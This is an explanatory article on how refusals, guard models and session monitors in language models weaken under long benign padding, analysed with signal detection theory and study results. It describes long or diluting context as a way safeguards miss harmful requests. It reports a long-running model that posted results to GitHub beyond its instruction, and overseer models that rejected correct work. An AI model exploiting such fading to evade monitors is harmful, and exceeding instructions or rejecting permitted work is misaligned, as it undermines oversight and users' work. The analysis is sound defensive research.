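# Why safety checks in language models fade under long benign context

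## What a safety check is, and why it is compared with a human inspector

A safety check is any step at which a language model should detect harm and respond to it. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It can run as a chatbot, or as an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results. Safety checks can fail over a long exchange. For example, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT may refer a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually.

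Human inspectors have a problem that looks similar. Airport screeners and radiologists go through many harmless bags and scans to find the few that show something dangerous, and psychologists have spent decades measuring when they miss these and what helps. Some of those findings might apply to language models if models miss harm for the same reasons, but similar failures can have quite different causes.

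### A harmful request at the end of a long session

Suppose a bookkeeper spends an afternoon working with an AI agent. The agent opens several hundred invoices, renames the files, copies the totals into a spreadsheet and answers questions about them. Just before closing time, the bookkeeper asks it to backdate three invoices to get them past an auditor.

The agent receives that request together with the whole afternoon's messages and replies, which accumulate in its context window. Models process text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and the context window is the stretch of tokens a model can use at one time, including its own reply. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words by the estimate of AI Toolbox, a third-party guide.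 If the session has reached 100,000 words and the backdating request takes up 40 of them, the harmful share of the input (the fraction that the harmful passage occupies) is 0.04%. Dilution is the fall in that share as harmless text accumulates.

Several checks could stop the backdating. The agent itself may refuse. A guard model, a separate model that labels text safe or unsafe, may catch the request before the agent acts on it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) explains that a guard model can judge the user's prompt on the input side, or the prompt together with the response on the output side. It also notes that developers train and test guard models almost entirely on short text, so input as long as an afternoon's worth of invoices is unfamiliar to these models.

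The final safeguard is a monitor, a model that reads the record of another model's work and flags harmful actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why OpenAI built one. During internal trials, a model designed to work alone for very long periods was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It also published them on the public code-sharing site GitHub because the benchmark's instructions called for it. OpenAI also found cases where each step looked acceptable but the sequence as a whole did not. Its new monitor therefore reads the whole record of a session, and can pause the work and alert the user. A guard model can examine messages one at a time, but a monitor that looks for harm in a sequence has to read long text, where safety checks are suspected of fading.

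To test whether safety checks fade, researchers keep a harmful item fixed and surround it with harmless text, called benign padding. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded agents' tasks with random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on the task's topic and descriptions of other tasks, placed either before or after the task. In real use, several things change at once. By the end of the bookkeeper's afternoon, work has gone on for hours, hundreds of harmless requests have come before the harmful one, the input has grown long and the harmful share of it has shrunk. Any of these changes might explain a missed request.

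### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists score an inspector's decisions with a two-by-two table, and the same table works for a model. For instance, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to when language models should act, counting a hit when a model acts and should, and a false alarm when it acts and should not. Suppose a monitor reads the records of 1,000 work sessions, of which 10 contain something harmful. The numbers in brackets are invented for the example.

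| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Session contains harm** | Hit (7) | Miss (3) |
| **Session is harmless** | False alarm (20) | Correct rejection (970) |

The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the check flags, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake, here 20 out of 990, or about 2%. Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all inspected items that are harmful, here 1%.

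Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when prevalence is this low. The monitor in the table gets 97.7% of its decisions right, but a broken monitor that never raised an alarm would get 99% right and catch nothing. Prevalence is often even lower in real inspection. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reports three or four cases of cancer per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, whereas a standard laboratory search task has a target on half of its trials.

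These terms vary between fields, which can confuse readers. In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate, as Wolfe notes, while in psychology it means how well a judge separates targets from everything else, regardless of how readily the judge raises the alarm. Machine-learning researchers call the hit rate "recall". Chen and colleagues report both "unsafe recall", which is the hit rate, and "safe recall", which is the share of harmless items that a guard model clears, so false alarms rise when safe recall falls.

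When the safety check is a refusal, the refusal itself is the alarm, and it needs careful scoring. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals they saw in long contexts. If a model loses track of a harmful task and declines to continue, its refusal counts as a hit. Showing that the hit was accidental requires checking how the model behaves on harmless tasks. Timing also matters, because a refusal that comes after an agent has carried out half of a harmful task is not a real refusal.

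### Two human failures, and the limits of the likeness

People get worse at detecting signals the longer they keep watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces its laboratory study to N. H. Mackworth, who in 1948 had people watch for brief, occasional signals over long periods. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes it in tasks ranging from finding a letter among other letters to screening X-rays.

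The two effects also arise in different situations. In classic vigilance experiments, the targets appear only briefly, so an observer who looks away misses them. Wolfe points out that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A model is closer to the radiologist in this respect, because the harmful passage remains in its context window while it produces a verdict.

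Some researchers already borrow the language of tiredness. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses "cognitive fatigue" for a measurable decline as a model generates long text, in which its attention to the prompt decays and its internal representations drift. The term labels a pattern in the model's workings and leaves open whether anything in the model resembles a tired person. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) is more cautious and uses human vigilance research only as a source of hypotheses, on the grounds that the decline in human vigilance is a matter of attention and physiology with "no obvious analogue in a stateless next-token predictor". "Stateless" means that nothing carries over from one reply to the next except the text, so the same model reads the bookkeeper's first and last requests, and only its input changes.

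That seems like the right starting point. A shared pattern is a reason to test for a shared cause, and the tests should make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

### Four explanations and what they predict

On the **time-on-task** explanation, a judge gets worse because it has been working for a long time. Human observers score fewer hits as a watch goes on, and Klein and Feltmate report that false alarms often fall too. An observer may start to demand more evidence before responding, or may become less able to tell signals from non-signals. The observer may also stop paying attention for stretches, which reduces both hits and false alarms. If the explanation applies to a model, the model should score fewer hits, and probably raise fewer false alarms, as it completes more turns or judgments, even if the length of the input and the share of harmful input stay the same. The explanation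 gives no reason to expect a decline in a guard model that receives each message in a fresh context, however many messages it has already judged.

When targets are rare, inspectors come to expect none and require more evidence before raising the alarm. Psychologists call this evidence threshold the criterion. Raising it lowers both hits and false alarms but doesn't change the inspector's ability to tell targets from other items. Caruso and colleagues find this pattern when they pool the human experiments. People learn how rare targets are partly from feedback on their answers. A model might learn this from its training data or from a long run of harmless items earlier in the same context. If it does, its hits and false alarms should both fall as harmful items become rarer, with the length of each item held constant.

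**Dilution of the evidence.** The harmful passage becomes a small part of the model's input and so has less influence on the verdict, even though the judge and its expectations haven't changed. Hits should fall as the harmful share falls. False alarms should stay roughly level, because a harmless item contains no harmful passage to dilute, although they might drop a little where an innocent phrase used to set off the alarm. Chen and colleagues devised a control that repeats the harmful passage until it fills the whole input, which makes the text long without diluting anything. If dilution is the cause, detection should remain largely intact on these inputs.

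However, word count may be too crude a measure of dilution. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) had small models retrieve a number from a long text. Neutral filler barely affected most of the models, but statements that resembled the evidence made them much worse at the task. Retrieving a number is different from judging harm, but the result suggests that the kind of text around a harmful passage can matter as much as the amount.

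Models may get worse at many tasks when the input is long, including noticing harm. Anthropic's documentation uses "context rot" to mean the decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest version of this idea, arguing that length by itself lowers performance on mathematics, question answering and coding, even when a model can recite every fact it needs. If so, a model might find the backdating request, repeat it word for word and still fail to work out that it should refuse. OpenAI mentions a related weakness in its long-running models, which were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions.

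A model that is losing its general ability should catch fewer harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones, although it may instead drift towards one answer and refuse nearly everything or nearly nothing. Performance on tasks unrelated to safety is therefore a better test. If general loss is the cause, the padding that weakens the safety check should also worsen performance on those tasks, as Hadeliya and colleagues observed in several of their agents. How much of this loss is due to length alone is disputed, since Liu argues that one of the methods Du and colleagues used to support their claim causes damage of its own.

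### Why the cause matters

All four explanations predict fewer hits, so a falling hit rate is not enough to distinguish them. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make the same point about vigilance research in *Beyond detection rate*, where a drop in detections can come from weaker discrimination or from a changed criterion. Measuring false alarms helps rule out some explanations, but time on task and rarity can both lower the false alarm rate. To separate those two effects, an experimenter has to vary one factor while holding the other constant.

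The remedies differ more than the symptoms do. A tired inspector needs a break. An inspector who expects to find nothing needs a lower threshold for raising an alarm, and whoever runs the checkpoint must then accept more false alarms. A model whose evidence is diluted may need neither of these. Lowering its threshold would catch some of the missed items, but it would leave the evidence just as diluted and cause more needless interruptions, which OpenAI has had to keep tuning its session monitor to reduce. Giving the model the text in smaller pieces would address the dilution directly. Shorter inputs might also help if the model has a general loss of ability, but so might using a more capable model.

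In 2025, OpenAI described two faults in ChatGPT that needed different repairs. Safety training could degrade as a conversation grew, and the company said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations. Separately, the classifiers that block harmful content sometimes underestimated its severity and let it through, so the company was adjusting their thresholds. Someone who saw only the harmful replies could not have told which repair was needed.

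Starting a new session is the closest thing a model has to a break. It removes the earlier turns and the long run of harmless items, shortens the input, and makes the harmful content a larger share of it. If the agent refuses to backdate the invoices in a new session, the bookkeeper's employer has a working fix, but any of the four causes could have been behind the original failure.

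## Telling weaker detection from a higher threshold for alarm

Signal detection theory uses a judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate to measure sensitivity (d', read "d prime") separately from the criterion (c), which is the threshold for alarm. Researchers developed the theory for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists then adopted it.

The theory assumes that the evidence each item gives the judge lies on a single scale. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, a disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In its made-up figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units of pressure and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 units or more will miss some diseased eyes and diagnose glaucoma in some healthy ones. Lowering the threshold to 20 catches more disease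 but also misdiagnoses more healthy eyes. To reduce both kinds of error, the doctor needs a measurement on which the two groups overlap less.

For a guard model, the evidence might be the probability it assigns to the label "unsafe". A chatbot that either refuses or complies shows only its decision, so a researcher has to use its hits and false alarms to infer how well it detects harm and where its threshold is.

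### Calculating d' and c

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Spreadsheets include it (NORM.S.INV in Excel).

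The invented monitor with 7 hits and 20 false alarms had a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2.02%, so:

- z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.0202) = −2.05
- d' = 0.52 + 2.05 = 2.57
- c = −½ (0.52 − 2.05) = 0.76

A d' of 0 means the monitor cannot tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. A d' of 2.57 means the average harmful session gives about two and a half standard deviations more evidence than the average harmless one. The criterion is 0 when the threshold sits halfway between the two averages, and positive when the monitor needs more evidence than that to raise the alarm. These figures are uncertain because there were only ten harmful sessions, and one more hit would have raised d' to 2.89.

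Suppose a monitor's hit rate falls from 90% in short sessions to 70% in long ones. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Long sessions, higher threshold | 70% | 2.1% | 2.56 | 0.75 |
| Long sessions, weaker evidence | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

Only the weaker evidence lowers d'.

In the bottom row, c has risen to 0.38 although the monitor's threshold hasn't moved. This is because c measures the threshold's distance from the halfway point between the harmless and harmful averages. When harmful items give less evidence, their average falls, so the halfway point moves down and the threshold is further above it. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* measures the criterion from the harmless average instead, which makes it equal to the z of the correct-rejection rate, 1.28 in both the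 top and bottom rows. Dilution should lower hits and leave false alarms roughly level, so it can raise c in the same way. Anyone who finds a higher c in long text should therefore check the false-alarm rate before concluding that the model's threshold for alarm has risen.

### The best threshold depends on prevalence and costs

A judge with a fixed d' can still choose where to set the threshold, and the best setting depends on how common the targets are and how bad each kind of error is. Landy derives the best threshold by comparing the expected value of raising the alarm with that of staying silent.

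Call the prevalence p. The stake on a harmful item is the difference in value between catching it and missing it. The stake on a harmless item is the difference between clearing it and raising a false alarm. An alarm is worth raising when

P(harmful, given the evidence) × stake on a harmful item > P(harmless, given the evidence) × stake on a harmless item

Bayes' rule splits these probabilities into what the judge knew beforehand, which is the prevalence, and what the evidence adds. The contribution of the evidence is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable this much evidence is from a harmful item than from a harmless one. After rearranging, the judge should raise the alarm when the likelihood ratio is greater than

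β = (1 − p)/p × (stake on a harmless item ÷ stake on a harmful item)

To turn β into a criterion, assume that the evidence from harmful and harmless items follows two bell curves of equal width. Measured from the halfway point, the harmful curve has its centre at +d'/2 and the harmless curve at −d'/2. At a distance x from the halfway point, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio then works out at d' times x. The best criterion is therefore

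c = ln(β)/d'

The table applies this to a judge with a d' of 2.5.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Best c | Targets missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 0.92 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the ideal judge misses 11% of targets when half the items are targets and 72% when only one in a hundred is, even though it can tell targets from other items just as well in both cases.

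If all errors count equally, this judge does better with its higher threshold, despite missing 72% of targets. Among 10,000 items with 100 targets, it misses about 72 and raises about 10 false alarms, for a total of about 82 errors. With the threshold back at the halfway point, it would miss only about 11 targets but raise about 1,050 false alarms, for a total of about 1,061 errors.

Misses and false alarms are rarely equally bad, though. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the high threshold produces a loss of more than 7,000 units on those 10,000 items, and the halfway threshold about 2,100. The best criterion returns to zero. Landy points out that airport screeners and radiologists face opposing pressures, because the rarity of targets favours a high threshold and the harm from a miss favours a low one.

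A judge that misses most rare targets may have the right threshold for the weights it was given for misses and false alarms, but those weights may not match the harm each error does in practice. A developer who tunes a monitor for overall accuracy weights the two errors equally, perhaps without meaning to. A more capable model tuned the same way would miss fewer targets, but the quickest fix is to correct the weights and lower the threshold.

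The best threshold also depends on sensitivity, because d' is in the denominator. At 1% prevalence and equal costs, an ideal judge whose d' falls from 2.5 to 1.5 should miss 99% of targets and hardly ever raise the alarm. Weaker detection can therefore also lead a well-tuned judge to set a higher threshold, in which case both contribute to the misses.

In practice nobody knows exactly how much harm a miss does, but the best criterion, c, depends on the logarithm of that harm, so doubling it lowers c by only 0.28 when d' is 2.5. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, write the average payoff as the sum of the payoffs for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, each weighted by how often it happens. An operator with test data can calculate this sum at every possible threshold and pick the best, without assuming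 bell curves.

The formula describes an ideal judge. Landy reports that people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that language models often respond too little or too much to a stated base rate.

### ROC curves and unequal variances

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe a judge at one threshold. If an experimenter moves the threshold from strict to lenient and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting, the points trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A guessing judge's curve follows the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, and a better judge's curve bows towards the top left corner. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that the judge will pick out the harmful item when shown one harmful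 and one harmless item.

Swets and colleagues give an example from breast screening. A radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer might find 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. Acting on a 2% probability might find 95% of cancers and alarm 50% of healthy women. These rates give a d' of 1.68 at the stricter threshold and 1.64 at the more lenient one, so the radiologist is almost equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue in both cases. By lowering the threshold, the radiologist finds 15 more of every hundred cancers but alarms 30 more of every hundred healthy women.

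This check works only if the two bell curves are equally wide. Harmless items could easily vary more than harmful ones if a test places one narrow type of harmful request among very mixed harmless text. Suppose harmless items average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful items average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 1.5 gives 84% hits and 6.7% false alarms, so the formula gives a d' of 2.5. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers hits to 50%, false alarms to 2.3% and d' to 2.0. Only the threshold has changed, but the lower d' makes it look as if sensitivity has been lost.

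Raising the threshold can also increase d' when sensitivity hasn't changed. If harmful items vary twice as much as harmless ones and their average is 3, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 lowers hits from 84% to 69% but raises d' from 2.0 to 2.5. An increase like that could mask a real loss of sensitivity.

Verde, Macmillan and Rotello (2006) found that unequal variances bias the common single-threshold measures of sensitivity, however many trials an experimenter runs. As a result, researchers too often find a difference in sensitivity where none exists, as the simulations in *Type I error rates and power analyses* (2008) show. The risk was lowest when the measure suited the data. In *Empirical Recognition Memory Data Reveal Type-I Error Rates of Different Sensitivity Measures*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein report that every commonly used measure mixed up sensitivity and bias in simulations,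 and that only a version they had proposed themselves was valid.

Graded scores give several points on the curve, so an experimenter can use them to check the assumption that the bell curves for harmful and harmless items are equally wide. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, plotting the z of the hit rate against the z of the false-alarm rate gives a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the harmless items divided by that of the harmful items, so a slope of 1 means equal widths. Stanislaw and Todorov stress that an experimenter cannot test this assumption with yes-or-no answers alone. Graded scores also allow a comparison of the whole curve for short text with the one for long text. If the two curves coincide and the model has only moved along them, its threshold has changed. If the curve for long text lies lower, the model has become worse at telling harmful from harmless.

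A curve can even fall below the diagonal. When Laubrock asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI, their answers often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. In pilot work, the confidence ratings of GPT-5.4-mini gave an area under the curve of only 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the prompt. As Laubrock argues, a bias towards answering "human" affects all texts alike, so it cannot cause this reversal. Changing the threshold would not fix a safety check with this fault.

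### What a valid test needs

A test of fading needs harmless items at every length. Some experimenters pad only the harmful requests, so they have no false-alarm rate for long text and cannot calculate d' or c there. The harmless items should also match the harmful ones in topic, format and padding. For the bookkeeper's agent, a request to backdate three invoices could be paired with a request to correct three invoices whose dates were wrong. With blander harmless items, a model could score well just by reacting to the word "backdate".

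The experimenter also has to decide in advance how to score garbled answers. Suppose that in long text a guard model flags 60 of 100 harmful items, clears 20 and gives garbled answers for the other 20. Dropping the garbled answers gives a hit rate of 75%, while counting them as unflagged gives 60%. If garbled answers become more common as the text grows, this choice could create an apparent decline or hide a real one. For a deployed check, it is sensible to score garbled answers according to how the surrounding software would treat them, and to report their number at each length.

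Rates of 0% and 100% need a correction because their z-scores are infinite. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of alarms and 1 to the number of items, separately for harmful and harmless items. Its advocates apply it even when no rate is extreme. It barely affects ordinary data. In Landy's example, with 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in another 60, d' changes from 1.17 to 1.15.

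When the observed rates are near 0% or 100%, however, d' depends largely on the correction. A model that raises no false alarms on 20 harmless items gets a corrected false-alarm rate of 2.4%, while one that raises none on 200 gets 0.25%, and that difference alone adds about 0.8 to d'. A test with 200 short items and 20 long ones could therefore show sensitivity falling with length in a model that never raised a false alarm at either length. Using the same number of items at every length avoids this, and so does choosing items hard enough to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%.

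If the model allows it, the experimenter should record a graded score, such as the probability of the "unsafe" label or a rating from 1 to 5. A five-point rating gives four points on the ROC curve, because each boundary between ratings can serve as a threshold. Calculating d' and c for each model before combining results is also safer. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling data only from judges with similar sensitivity and bias.

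### Models that check other models' work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, September 2026) shows the method in use, along with some of its difficulties. In the study, five language models acted as overseers that accept or reject another model's work. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to satisfy several requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations met every requirement, and half broke exactly one. When a recommendation was wrong, the overseer could always see a customer review that revealed the error.

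The researchers varied the procedural trace, a written account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. Some recommendations came with no trace, some with a four-step summary and some with a detailed check of every requirement. The most elaborate trace added a claim that the assistant had re-examined the requirement that the wrong recommendations broke. Across three runs of each condition, the overseers made 4,560 judgments, and the researchers dropped nine they could not parse. The table gives pooled results for the half of the experiment in which the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. A hit here means rejecting a wrong recommendation.

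| Trace | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 75% | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 70% | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers became less accurate because they rejected more correct work, but they still caught practically every error. Chen, Zheng and colleagues conclude that traces shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. The extra text made these overseers more likely to raise the alarm, which is the opposite of fading. Length alone probably wasn't the reason, since the longest trace caused no more false alarms than the detailed one.

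The evidence for the higher false-alarm rate is strong, but the evidence for steady sensitivity is weaker. When the hit rate is 100%, d' depends heavily on the log-linear correction and the number of trials. A perfect score on ten times as many wrong recommendations would have given the detailed trace a d' of about 3.3 instead of 2.66. Sensitivity could also have fallen somewhat without producing any misses, because the errors were easy to spot. The researchers acknowledge that better-hidden errors might give a different result.

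Pooling also hides large differences between the models. With the most elaborate trace, qwen3-next-80b rejected 96% of correct recommendations, up from 58% with no trace. Two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Overseers had often rejected correct work because they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, and naming the restaurant in each review cut qwen3-next-80b's rate of false alarms from 96% to 65%. With the names added, false alarms still rose as the trace became more detailed in the three models other than Claude.

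The overseers also rated their own confidence, but these ratings would not have provided a useful graded score for every model. On correct recommendations, qwen3-next-80b's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected them and 94.9 when it rightly accepted them, so no threshold on the rating could separate its mistakes from its good decisions.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that in a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the detailed trace prevents about 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms. It is worth having only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If just 1% of recommendations were wrong and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to do nearly 1,500 times as much harm.

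## Testing whether a model still refuses after long benign text

Hadeliya and colleagues gave four models, working as agents, the same harmful tasks surrounded by increasing amounts of text, and counted how often the models refused. They also ran harmless tasks with the same padding, so a reader can tell whether a model has stopped refusing or can no longer do the tasks.

### How the test works

The tasks come from AgentHarm, a public benchmark with 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation, along with harmless tasks for comparison. Each task needs several simulated tools, such as a search engine and a social media account. Each task comes in four wordings, with or without a hint about the first tool to use and with or without step-by-step instructions. Hadeliya and colleagues used only the easiest wording, which includes both kinds of help, so that failures in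 long text would reflect the padding more than the difficulty of the task.

The padding ran from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. GPT-4.1-nano was also tested with 800,000 tokens, while GPT-5 was tested only up to 150,000 because it could not handle 200,000. The padding was random tokens, fiction, reference articles or descriptions of other tasks. The first three kinds are harmless, but the task descriptions aren't benign because some of the tasks are harmful. The agent has instructions to ignore them, but a refusal might still be a reaction to the padding.

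Padding placed before the task imitates a context full of earlier work, like the bookkeeper's afternoon of invoices, while padding placed after it imitates a user who sets a task and then adds a lot of material. The main refusal results use random tokens placed after the task, which differs from the bookkeeper's situation in both content and position. When the researchers moved the padding in front of the task, the task scores of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast fell more slowly. The main results may therefore overstate the damage when a harmful request comes at the end of a session.

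Each run gets two separate marks. A rubric scores how much of the task the agent completed, for example whether it called the right tools in the right order. A second language model reads the exchange with the padding removed and decides whether the agent refused. An agent that refuses partway through counts as refusing but keeps credit for the steps it completed.

GPT-5 often offers a safe alternative instead of a flat refusal, and the small model that judged the other agents did not recognize these answers as refusals. The researchers therefore used a stronger judge with stricter instructions for GPT-5, so its refusal rate is not fully comparable with the other agents' rates.

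### Results for the four models

The table shows the results with random tokens after the task.

| Model and context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, then fell somewhat by 800,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2 million | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200,000 | Fell to zero at 200,000 |
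| GPT-5, 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 | Stable up to 10,000, with no longer tests |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 128,000 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000, then jumped near the limit of its window | Fell by 10 percentage points at the longest padding |

One paper gives two different figures for Grok 4 Fast. Its abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the body describes the rate as "half as high" as the original 80%, which would be about 40%. Both figures are consistent with refusals falling by at least half.

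These changes are too large to be due to chance. With 44 tasks, a measured refusal rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, and GPT-4.1-nano started at 5%. Hadeliya and colleagues also find that refusal rates change earlier in some categories of harm than in others, but the evidence for this is much weaker because each of the eight categories has only five or six tasks.

If dilution were the cause, refusals would fall as the harmful share of the text shrinks. They do fall in Grok 4 Fast, but they rise in GPT-4.1-nano, so dilution cannot be the main reason for the change in that model. Time on task is also an unlikely cause, because the padding arrives in one block and the agent has done no work when it starts reading.

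The kind of padding mattered as well as the amount. GPT-4.1-nano scored best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and, last, other task descriptions. A test that uses only random tokens may therefore give a poor estimate of how a model would behave after an afternoon of processing invoices. Testers should report the type, position and length of the padding along with the refusal rate.

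### When a model neither refuses nor complies

Grok 4 Fast refused less in long contexts, but it also became less able to do tasks, so its refusal rate alone does not show that a safety check faded. At 200,000 tokens the model could not do harmless tasks, and its score on harmful tasks collapsed over the same range, between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. An agent that has lost track of its instructions might produce an irrelevant answer, which the judge does not count as a refusal and which does not count as harm under the rubric.

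The harmless tasks help to separate the possibilities:

| What has happened | Refusals of harmful tasks | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal has faded | Fall | Rise | About the same |
| The model has lost the task | Rise or fall | Fall | Fall |
| The model refuses harmful tasks more readily | Rise | Fall | About the same |

By this standard, DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the clearest sign of fading. With 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and completed more of the harmful tasks than with no padding, while its performance on harmless tasks held up fairly well. The effect was small, and it reversed as the model approached the limit of its context window.

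At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano seems to have both lost ability and refused more often. Its score on harmless tasks fell to half its original level, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to 60%, a drop of about a third. If the loss of ability halved both scores, the two changes together would leave the harmful score at 32% of its original level, close to the measured result. If the extra refusals had been equally common on harmless tasks, the two scores should have fallen by similar proportions. This is a rough check on rounded figures, but it hints that the model was still responding to harm in at least some of those refusals.

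A better check is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless tasks a model refuses, which Hadeliya and colleagues plot by length. Grok 4 Fast refused some harmless tasks. In a hypothetical example, a model's refusals of harmful tasks rise from 5% to 40%. If it refuses 1% of harmless tasks throughout, its d' rises from 0.68 to 2.07, and it has become much better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. If its refusals of harmless tasks rise from 1% to 30%, its d' falls from 0.68 to 0.27, and it can barely tell them apart.

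The researchers ran this control on GPT-5 only up to 10,000 tokens, because its results on harmless tasks were stable to that point and longer runs were expensive. Its high refusal rate at 150,000 tokens would be more reassuring with evidence that the model could still do ordinary work at that length.

Hadeliya and colleagues also classify refusals by timing. They call a refusal immediate if it comes straight after the task description, and delayed if the agent has already used at least one tool. Only a small percentage of refusals were delayed, but their share grew in long contexts, especially in Grok 4 Fast. The model may have detected harm later, or the early steps may have looked harmless and the agent stopped when it reached the harmful one.

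A single refusal rate doesn't separate immediate refusals from delayed ones. If the bookkeeper's agent backdates two invoices and refuses the third, the refusal judge records a success. It is better to count only immediate refusals as successes and report delayed ones separately, noting what the agent had already done. If the agent also abandons harmless tasks partway through, some of its delayed refusals may be failures to finish.

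It is also unclear whether the refusals came from the models themselves. The researchers reached three of the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' models, and they could not rule out safety filters run by those companies. A change in refusals as the context grows could come from such a filter instead of the model, and would then need a different remedy.

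### Text on the same subject as the request

Unlike random tokens, real documents are often related to the harmful request. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 1,543 risky instructions. Each came with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. Three copies of GPT-4o mini scored the answers. One set out the risks in the instruction, one summarised the documents, and the third used both to judge whether the answer was safe. The verdicts were right for 92% of a test set of 500 answers.

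Every model gave fewer safe answers with the documents than with the instruction alone. The drop ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 61 for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring with documents. Each model then answered twice, once with the instruction at the start and once with it at the end, and both answers had to be safe, whereas one safe answer was enough without documents.

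Even if long text had no effect on a model's safety, the model would pass both tests less often than it would pass one. If the two answers were independent, a model that is safe 90% of the time would pass both tests 81% of the time. The table compares rates calculated this way with the actual results.

| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Expected for two independent answers | Safe, with documents |
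|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The scoring could account for the whole fall in Mixtral-8x7B and about three quarters of the fall in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two answers to the same instruction are probably not independent, so the scoring likely contributed less than this. Even assuming independence, Llama-3.1-8B scored more than 40 points below what the scoring alone would produce, so the documents had a large effect on at least some models.

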